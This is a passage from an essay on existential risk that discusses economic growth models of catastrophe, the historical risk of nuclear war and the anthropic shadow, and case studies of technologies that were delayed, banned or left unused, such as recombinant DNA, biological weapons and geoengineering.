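In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord considered the effect of bringing all future progress forward by one year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid impact, this replaces a year at the present level with one at the far more advanced level reached by the end. If progress itself causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity simply loses a year. Ord concluded that the value of general progress depends on which kind of end is more likely, and that we know very little about this.

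His fixed date corresponds to a danger that technology does not affect, and his moving date to a catastrophe that happens when technology reaches a certain level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the possibility that further technology ends a danger. If nuclear arsenals threaten us every year until someone invents a way to make them harmless, inventing it a year earlier removes a year of danger.

### Rivals, institutions and uneven progress

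The Kuznets curve relies on one planner acting for everyone. In an online discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter quoted researcher Carl Shulman's objection that wealth is not the main obstacle to safety. If countries could coordinate and understood the dangers, he argued, they could already have high consumption with very little risk. If they cannot coordinate, fear of conquest may drive them to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Two wealthy rivals might each gladly give up a tenth of their income to eliminate both arsenals, but neither could achieve that by disarming alone.

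This seems to me the most serious objection to the curve. Growth could make such a rivalry worse by paying for larger arsenals. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh also argued that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, because safety benefits people in other countries and future generations, who do not pay for it.

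Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that real policy may be far from optimal, and give an example in which this reverses their result. In the example, institutions improve at a rate that does not depend on technology, so the hazard at time t is A/(1+t)², where A is the level of technology. The total hazard over all time is finite if A grows like the square root of 1+t, but if people speed up technology so that A grows like (1+t)^1.5, the total becomes infinite and survival is impossible. This happens because regulators, courts and treaties do not improve any faster when technology does. They think such a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth, but an arms race could be both.

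Harris reports that Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that advances in technology, rather than consumption, cause the most worrying risks. A society could consume less and still be just as able to engineer a virus. Holness-Tofts, in *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, similarly asked whether it makes sense to model nuclear weapons as consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model avoids this criticism because its hazard rises directly with technology. But people in that model still reduce the hazard by giving up consumption, which would do little about easy nukes unless the money bought some way of finding and stopping the bombers.

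The results also apply only when everything speeds up together. Progress in AI or biotechnology may well be faster than progress in safety, and choosing which technologies to speed up could matter more than the overall pace. Slowing AI alone is not a general slowdown, so the 2024 paper does not support the suggestion Faster, please! draws from it, that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, and in their model growth makes people safer partly because it leads to severe regulation sooner.

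In *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, Snodin found some common objections to the 2020 paper weak and some less common ones strong, and advised readers not to change their views much because of it. That advice is still reasonable for the size of any effect. But the reasoning behind the state-risk result is sound, and it corrects the common assumption that going slower must be safer.

### Models and the filter claim

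Representing technology by a single rising number assumes much of what the filter claim asserts, because a society can move through the levels quickly or slowly but cannot reach level 10 without passing through level 9. The models therefore show what follows if a civilization cannot skip a particular weapon, not whether a real one could. Even under that assumption, not all of the results support the filter claim. Jones's planner survives by stopping, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's survives by limiting its use of technologies it already has, and limits it further as it gets richer.

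In this analysis, the argument against a permanent plateau helps the filter claim most, because it supports the premise that there is no acceptable stopping place. But it assumes that a society's safety stops improving when its technology does. Suppose a society stopped inventing when its risk was 0.1 per cent a year, then halved that risk every century by dismantling weapons and strengthening treaties. Its total hazard would be about 0.14, giving it an 87 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

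A civilization that keeps advancing may also eventually need to become safer without further technological progress. The Kuznets curve requires endless growth, but technological maturity is close to a ceiling. In the model, a society that reached the ceiling and still faced a constant risk, however small, would eventually perish, as it would if it stopped at a lower level. It could survive only if it kept becoming safer at the same level of technology. If people can do that at technological maturity, it is not obvious why they could never do it earlier.

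## The nuclear record and what survival proves

Economic models of existential risk need an estimate of the yearly risk, and nuclear weapons provide the only long record that anyone could base one on.

### Two calculations

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air undergo fusion. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon judged this practically impossible, and physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory later studied the question in more detail. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the analysis in 1946, concluding that the air would always radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The first atomic test,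 Trinity, had already taken place in July 1945 without igniting the air.

In March 1954 the laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that the designers understood the physics but had left one form of lithium, which contributed most of the energy, out of their model of the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

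Los Alamos got the ignition calculation right and the Bravo calculation wrong. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, but the Bravo designers were experts who knew the stakes were high, and they still overlooked an important reaction. A similar oversight in the ignition analysis could have been fatal.

Ord and colleagues draw a general lesson about very small risks. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

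P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own figure. These assumptions are not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An influential safety argument for one American particle collider had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, while the calculated risk was below 2 in a billion per year.

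If an argument that a catastrophe is unlikely turns out to be flawed, the catastrophe may still be unlikely, but usually nobody knows how unlikely. Several independent arguments are more reliable than one because they are unlikely to all be flawed. The physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole gave three arguments that it was safe, so that a later argument could still hold if the earlier ones failed.

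This correction matters most when the calculated risk is tiny, and would barely change an estimate of 10 per cent. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war are usually not tiny, and their main weakness is that people have to guess many of the inputs.

### Near misses

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the bunker, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) recounts that Petrov had no hard evidence for this, and that standard procedure required him to treat the alarm as real. But the satellite system was only a few months old, and it made no sense to him that the United States would attack with just five missiles. Investigators later found that sunlight on the satellites' sensors had set off the alarm.

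During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) reports two conflicting accounts of what happened on board. In one, the commander ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In the other, Arkhipov helped calm the commander down, and the submarine never came close to firing.

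Accidents could also have caused a nuclear explosion. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* describes a 1961 case in which a bomber carrying two nuclear weapons broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to a report the government later declassified, a single low-voltage switch prevented a major catastrophe. An explosion there might have killed a great many people without starting a war.

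Baum and colleagues compiled a list of 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. They did not use the list to estimate the probability of nuclear war, because that would require judging how close each incident came, and experts disagree about this. Some historians think many incidents came very close, while at least one thinks none has since the Second World War.

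They also describe a calculation by the engineer Martin Hellman that shows how much estimates of the risk depend on such judgments. Hellman estimated that events that could start a crisis like the Cuban one occur 0.06 times a year, and that a third of them lead to such a crisis. The historical evidence for these two figures is limited, since Hellman counted only three such events. There is no historical record for the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or for the chance that this leads to full-scale war. Hellman let each range from 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the four numbers gives a yearly risk of between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. Over fifty years, the risk from this one kind of crisis is between 1 and 22 per cent.

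### Was the chance of escape below half?

Lundgren estimated that the crises of the Cold War together carried a 14 per cent risk of nuclear war. He began with the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy put it at 1 per cent. Lundgren gave the two opinions equal weight, which makes 21 per cent. He then lowered this because neither side took a major military step, such as invading Cuba, and because other crises also ended peacefully.

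Lundgren treated accidents and false alarms in a similar way. He estimated how many there had been, gave more weight to the most dangerous kinds, and counted only the Petrov incident as a case in which the system mistook a mishap for an attack. Petrov had not made that mistake, but Lundgren reasoned that an officer who followed procedure would have passed on the alarm as genuine. The resulting estimate was a risk of 35 per cent. Without the Petrov incident it would have been 15 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on how one interprets that incident.

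Lundgren estimates that the crises and mishaps that occurred carried a combined 44 per cent chance of nuclear war. His main figure, 61 per cent, also counts events that could easily have happened but did not, such as a major Cold War crisis after the mid-1970s. By then, he thinks, both sides were under pressure to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, and he estimates that a crisis like the Cuban one would have carried a 37 per cent risk, up from 14 per cent in 1962. The 61 per cent also includes the chance that a conventional world war would have turned nuclear. It leaves a 39 per cent chance of getting through the period without a nuclear war.

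Many of the inputs are guesses, such as a 30 per cent chance that a mishap mistaken for an attack during a crisis would lead to war. When Lundgren halved or doubled ten of the main assumptions, the total ranged from 16 to 95 per cent. His calculation is a good reason not to be confident that the danger was small, but only weak evidence that it was above 50 per cent.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that the probability of nuclear war had always been close to zero. He argued that nuclear weapons make it so obvious how destructive a war would be that leaders who have them become very cautious, even if they are aggressive in other ways. John Mueller, another political scientist, reached a similar conclusion but argued that nuclear weapons had made little difference. In his view, the major powers did not want another world war because they remembered the first two and were satisfied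 enough with the postwar order.

Scott Sagan replied to Waltz that war could still begin through accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation. This is a strong objection to putting the probability of war near zero, since a leader who is thoroughly deterred from attacking may still retaliate against an attack that is not happening. But Petrov's reasoning gives Waltz and Mueller some support. He doubted the alarm partly because such an attack would have been irrational. If each side believes that the other does not want war, its officers are more likely to question a warning. That protection is weakest in a crisis, when an attack seems plausible.

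### The arsenals today

The danger of nuclear war has changed since the Cold War, but it has not ended. Nine states now have roughly 12,000 warheads, down from a peak of about 70,000, and most belong to the United States and Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting those two countries' long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. China, which the treaty did not cover, has been expanding its arsenal. More than 90 countries have signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear states has joined it.

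These numbers do not directly give the probability of a nuclear disaster. A war with a few thousand warheads could still be a global disaster, and false alarms depend more on warning systems and launch procedures than on arsenal size. But limits and inspections also give each side information about the other, so losing them may make it harder to tell preparations for an attack from ordinary activity.

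### Aum Shinrikyo

The nuclear record mostly concerns governments that wanted to survive. The best-known group with more destructive aims and substantial resources is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, ample money and its own scientists. Its attempted biological attacks killed nobody. It then used nerve gas in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about twenty people and injuring thousands.

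The cult had money, scientists and a willingness to kill, but these were not enough to cause mass death with the methods available to it. Secrecy and obedience to an erratic leader probably made the technical work harder.

But the protection came mainly from technical difficulty rather than policing. The cult had been working on these weapons for years before the subway attack, and the police raided its main sites only afterward. The cult's failures therefore offer little reassurance about a technology as simple as the bomb in Bostrom's easy nukes story. They are also only one case, and even if half of all such groups were able to succeed, it would not be surprising if the first one failed.

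### The anthropic shadow

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 may be weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because nobody could look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) used the title phrase for the part of history that is hidden from us because we could not have survived it. They argued that we therefore tend to underestimate the risk of events that could cause our extinction.

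Their example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a 10 per cent chance of survival. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption, and humanity survives in all of them. The other 500 have an eruption, and humanity survives in only 50. That leaves 550 inhabited worlds, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. If the inhabitants estimated the risk from how often surviving worlds have had an eruption, they would get about 9 per cent instead of the true 50 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero.

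The philosopher Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this arithmetic is correct but that the conclusion does not follow. In the example, we already know the true risk and predict what survivors will see. Real survivors have to infer the risk from what they see, and they should take into account that survival was unlikely if the risk was high.

We can see the difference by extending the example to ten periods. Suppose there are 100,000 worlds where the chance of an eruption is 50 per cent per period, and another 100,000 where it is one in eleven. In both groups, each eruption leaves a 10 per cent chance of survival. After ten periods, about 100 worlds in the dangerous group and about 3,900 in the safer one have had exactly one eruption and are still inhabited. One eruption in ten periods is a typical history for a survivor in the dangerous group, as Ćirković and colleagues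 would expect. But that group has so few survivors that someone with this history is about forty times as likely to live in the safer group as in the dangerous one, so the observed frequency is still a good guide to the risk.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the history of Earth. Her existence does not depend on whether people on Earth survive, so the anthropic shadow does not affect her reasoning. She can treat the long absence of fatal eruptions as evidence that they are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same history, and Thomas sees no reason for him to conclude otherwise just because he could not have observed a fatal eruption. Toby Crisford made a similar point in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, comparing survival to a blue sky on a planet where the color of the sky is related to past catastrophes. A blue sky may be correlated with an unusually quiet history, but seeing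 the color gives people who already know that history no further evidence about the risk.

Some disagreement remains about how to reason from one's own existence. Commenting on a forum post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Lukas Finnveden described a case with two planets in which a small effect seems to remain. The yearly risk is either 50 or 10 per cent, with both equally likely at first. After a year of survival, ordinary updating reduces the probability of the higher risk to about 36 per cent. If people instead reason as though they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives in their universe, it falls only to about 38 per cent. Finnveden considers the second method unreasonable, and another commenter, trammell, doubted that the difference was an anthropic shadow.

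Thomas's argument is convincing, and if it is right, it removes the main example that Ord and colleagues give of a hidden flaw in a particle collider safety report. They object that the report relied on Earth's survival without correcting for this supposed bias. Their general warning about hidden flaws still stands, because the correction would then be a mistake that capable people had accepted for years.

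The shadow would matter little for nuclear war even if Thomas were wrong, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors. Baum and colleagues cite the shadow as a reason to think the risk is higher than the record suggests, but the correction would be small. Suppose a war had a 50 per cent chance of happening and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone if it did. Then about 47 per cent of the worlds that still had people would have had a nuclear war, which is close to the true risk of 50 per cent.

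### Have we just been lucky?

Survival is therefore evidence that the risk is low, but the record is short. War between nuclear powers became possible in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The table shows how likely 77 years without such a war would be at different levels of risk.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of none in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
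| 5% | 2% |

The record is strong evidence against an average risk of 5 per cent a year, but much weaker evidence for choosing between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two equally likely should favor the lower one by only two to one. Near misses might help decide between them, but only if historians could agree on how close each one came to nuclear war.

Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" not to have drawn a black ball. This is well supported as a claim about physics, since nobody chose how hard bomb materials would be to produce. It is much less clear whether humanity was also lucky to avoid nuclear war. If the risk was 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one was roughly that of winning a coin toss. If the risk was 0.1 per cent a year, humanity was likely to avoid one. The word "just" also leaves out what people did to reduce the danger. Bostrom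 himself partly credits treaties and efforts against proliferation for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a gray ball, not a black one. A nuclear war might well have killed hundreds of millions of people without ending civilization for good, so the nuclear record is weak evidence about the chance of surviving a black ball.

The only nuclear danger that humanity has got past, in the sense relevant to the filter claim, is the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the air. Nuclear arsenals remain dangerous for as long as they exist.

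## Historical cases of technologies delayed, banned or left unbuilt

The filter claim would be false if people could leave even one existentially dangerous technology alone for good. People have often delayed, banned or given up technologies, but few of these could have ended civilization, and the restraint was often temporary.

### The search for resisted technologies

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money does not count. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how common restraint is, because nobody counted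 the cases in which people went ahead.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also lists cases that seem plausible but that the group has not studied, such as fracking and airships.

The stakes in the three cases were large. According to Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, challenge trials might have brought forward Covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Limits on nuclear power have sometimes led to tens of billions of dollars in losses and thousands of deaths a year in a single country. Korzekwa thinks social norms were a major reason for the restraint, especially when enforceable rules backed them up. A drug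 company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would have risked its whole business, as well as a fine. Regulators also had little reason to give approval, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

Blocking a technology's use can also slow its improvement. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. After that, regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. This partly answers the worry that a forbidden technology will keep getting easier to develop as related research continues.

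Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone was really tempted. An earlier vaccine would have been very valuable to society, but its manufacturer might not have earned much more from it. He also thinks the public is badly mistaken about nuclear safety. If so, people can resist a technology that would have made them better off, which is encouraging about the strength of norms but less so about people's ability to choose the right technologies to resist.

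Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses cases like these to argue that technology does not follow an inevitable path. Grace argues that no deep economic force pushes people to build a machine that would probably destroy them, just as none pushes them to build one that is useless to everyone, though they might still build the destructive machine by mistake. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, including genetically modified food and human cloning. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against one type of streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year.

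Economic incentives can be weak even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold was killing his bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and she warns against treating a delay as worthless just because it can't last forever. That is a good point about policy, but the filter claim is about the eventual outcome, and both the vaccine trials and penicillin did go ahead.

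### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join genes from different species and grow the result in bacteria. The most common laboratory bacterium also lives in the human gut, and some researchers feared that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. Most of those who raised the alarm wanted to do the research themselves.

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but all observed it.

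About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that year, later wrote a history of the meeting, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). It describes a session at which lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation. The warnings made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next morning, an overwhelming majority voted that recombinant DNA research should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped launch the moratorium and now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

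The pause lasted seven months. The rules that replaced it required stronger containment for riskier experiments and postponed some entirely. No American law enforced them, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. It penalized one researcher, Martin Cline, who in 1980 used the technique on two patients abroad without authorization.

As experience showed that the dangers were small, the NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. Laboratories around the world now use recombinant DNA routinely, and patients with diabetes have taken insulin made with it since 1982.

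This was a successful delay. The scientists gained time to write safety rules and then went ahead, as most of them had always intended. We can't tell whether they would have given up the research permanently if it had proved dangerous. They would also have had trouble finding out whether it was dangerous, because the rules restricted some of the experiments that could have measured the risk. Korzekwa sees the same problem in geoengineering, where opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe and also oppose research that might show whether it is.

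### Biological weapons

By the middle of the twentieth century, several countries had programs to turn diseases into weapons. President Nixon ended the American program in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons.

The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly pursued biological weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that its leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to set up a huge new program based on genetic engineering. The most influential scientist behind the decision was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. He knew that Soviet biology had fallen behind and seems to have used weapons to get money for it. Former colleagues said he had remarked that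 the party would refuse to pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon.

Soviet leaders also doubted that the Americans had stopped. A delegation that visited former American weapons laboratories in 1972 complained that the tour was superficial. The United States had encouraged such doubts in the late 1960s by spreading false hints that it had a secret program. Zilinskas and his coauthor Milton Leitenberg called this deception "a horrendous mistake", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

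The Soviet program violated the convention on an enormous scale. It used nearly 50 scientific institutes and production sites under civilian cover and five military ones, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the full size of the program only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and ordered it to stop, though Russian officials have since resumed denying that it was offensive.

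The convention still has no formal verification system. Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention collapsed in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that a working group set up in 2022 had agreed on most of a draft report by August 2026, but the group needs consensus, and Russia and Iran had objected. Its final session is due to start on 7 December 2026, and a review conference will follow in 2027. The draft would only create another group to discuss verification, so inspections would not start soon even if countries adopted it.

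Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought Russia might still have parts of an offensive biological weapons program. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* notes that in 2024 the United States accused China of research on toxins with possible military uses. China says it complies with the convention and has never had an active biological weapons program.

Despite all this, biological weapons have not become widespread, as many people feared they would, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. The convention probably deserves some, but the weapons were also unreliable and could infect the attacker's own side, and the United States could give them up without losing much military strength because it had nuclear weapons. The convention also does not remove the ability to develop biological weapons. Biologists still study diseases to treat them,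 so a government that wanted such weapons today could start with far more knowledge than the Soviet Union had in 1972.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. It became much more practical after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. Some couples want it to avoid passing on a genetic disease, but most of them can already do so by having embryos screened. Others hope it could one day make children healthier or more intelligent.

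In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo before the method was safe and had broad public support. Many countries already prohibited such pregnancies. The US Congress stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to attempt them.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos, in the hope of protecting them from HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because there were much safer ways to prevent infection. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

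By the end of 2025, nobody had confirmed another such birth. Grace cites human genetic modification as a technology that countries have barely pursued, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. But the norm is under growing pressure. In May 2025, three organizations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Later that year, the American startups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics were openly working toward edited embryos, but said they would not use them until they had shown the method to be safe.

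### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles spread in the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts the potential benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. Dozens of governments could afford that, but none has tried it. The particles would have to be replaced continually, and they could change rainfall in countries that never agreed to the plan.

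Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have been a tiny step in this direction. Researchers planned to release no more than about two kilograms of material from a balloon some 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. They first wanted to test the balloon and its instruments over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups. The project's advisory committee recommended consulting the Swedish public first, and the researchers called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without releasing any particles.

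The opponents were mainly worried about what the research might lead to, since two kilograms of chalk-like dust would have done no noticeable harm. Some feared that a technical remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Scientists had long avoided the subject for similar reasons, until the respected atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers published each year rose more than twentyfold. A small community can maintain an effective taboo, but one prominent member may be able to end it.

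The restraint on outdoor tests has since weakened. In 2022 an American company, Make Sunsets, began releasing small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons and selling "cooling credits" to pay for it. Mexico responded by announcing a ban. In 2025 a British government agency included small outdoor experiments in a £57 million research program, and an Israeli-American company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop the technology. Tennessee and Florida passed laws against the technology in the same period.

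No one has deployed solar geoengineering on a scale that would affect the climate. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because geoengineering would work within months or years of starting and the worst harms from warming are still to come. A government that sees no need for it in 2026 might change its mind after a series of failed harvests.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Supporters hope this will help with vaccines and early warning. Critics fear the altered pathogen could escape, or the published results could help someone make a weapon.

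A dispute over research that makes viruses more dangerous became public in 2011, when two teams reported that they had made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding new experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review of proposed experiments.

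A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written stricter rules. He gave them 120 days to replace the broader policy, and they missed the deadline. He also asked for a strategy to cover research that the federal government does not fund, which the earlier pauses had not restricted.

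These limits have delayed some experiments but have not removed the ability to do them. A funding pause in one country does not apply to laboratories elsewhere, and ordinary work on vaccines and natural outbreaks continues to improve the same skills. Deciding which experiments to stop is also hard, because a researcher may not know in advance whether a change will make a virus more dangerous.

### Delay, non-use and permanent avoidance

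"Restraint" covers three different outcomes. People may delay a technology and then adopt it, as they did with recombinant DNA. They may be able to use a technology but decline to, as most governments have with biological weapons. Or they may avoid a technology permanently, which would contradict the filter claim if the technology were existentially dangerous. None of the five cases is a proven example of permanent avoidance.

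| Case | Duration of restraint | Verification | Commercial or military value | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Seven-month pause, then strict rules until about 1979 | None during the pause; funders' checks later | Very high commercial value | A few laboratories at first, soon many |
| Biological weapons | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet violation | No formal system | Some military value, but less for nuclear powers | Dozens of states |
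| Heritable genome editing | Since about 2015, with one known violator | Oversight of clinics, which He evaded | Small so far, but possibly large later | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics |
| Solar geoengineering | No large-scale use so far | Large-scale use would be visible; small tests might not be | Very high public value, but hard to sell | Dozens of states |
| Making pathogens more dangerous | US funding pauses in 2014–17 and from 2025 | Review of grants | Mainly scientific; some military potential | Many specialist laboratories |

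None of these restraints had strong verification from the start. They relied mostly on professional norms, funding rules and a lack of eager users. People adopted recombinant DNA soonest. It had the clearest commercial value, but it also helped that the feared dangers did not appear. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they give little reason to think that norms alone would hold back a technology that was very profitable and easy to hide.

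### What the record leaves out

Historians can easily overlook technological restraint. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, points out that an unbuilt weapon may appear only in a footnote. Edward Teller once proposed a 10-gigaton nuclear bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. States have also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, many of which still need proper study.

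The opposite mistake, seeing restraint where there was none, is just as easy to make, because a successful secret program also leaves little trace. A historian writing in 1985 might well have listed biological weapons among the best examples of restraint, even though the Soviet Union was then running the largest biological weapons program in history.

It is also hard to tell why people gave up a technology. Maas warns that we may wrongly assume an abandoned technology would never have worked. But people may have given up some of his own examples because the alternatives worked better. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Batteries at the time were heavy and gave a short range, which would have been a good reason to prefer petrol anyway. Teller's bomb likewise offered little that many smaller bombs could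 not do better, so its rejection does not show that people would reject a more useful weapon.

The abandoned nuclear programs are stronger evidence, since nuclear weapons clearly offer an advantage. But some of the states that gave up their programs had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and nine other states have nuclear weapons today. Restraint by most countries reduces the number of places where a nuclear war could start, but humanity as a whole still faces the danger.

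Because of these biases, the cases can't show how often people resist dangerous technologies, but a single good counterexample would still refute the filter claim. The harder problem is that a counterexample would have to be a technology that is existentially dangerous and stays unbuilt. Heritable genome editing and nuclear power are not existentially dangerous, and no technology has gone unbuilt long enough to show that it will stay that way.

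Fifty years of success is weak evidence that a ban will last, just as 77 years without nuclear war is weak evidence that the yearly risk is very low. A ban with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year is only about 1.6 times as likely to last fifty years as one with a 1 per cent chance. Over a thousand years, however, the stronger ban would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving, while the weaker one would almost certainly fail.

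### How much this weakens the completion conjecture

These cases are little evidence against the technological completion conjecture, which holds that continued research will eventually obtain every important capability that is physically possible. The conjecture sets no deadline, so delays do not contradict it. It also concerns what people *can* do, and in most of the five cases they already had the ability or kept moving toward it. For example, people have already edited embryos, so the conjecture would be right about embryo editing even if no one did it again.

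The cases are stronger evidence against the view that competition forces people to use whatever they can build. Governments have left some technologies they could afford undeployed for decades, and scientists have stopped promising work because they feared the consequences. This makes it more plausible that a civilization could leave a dangerous technology unused, at least if using it required a large, visible government effort.

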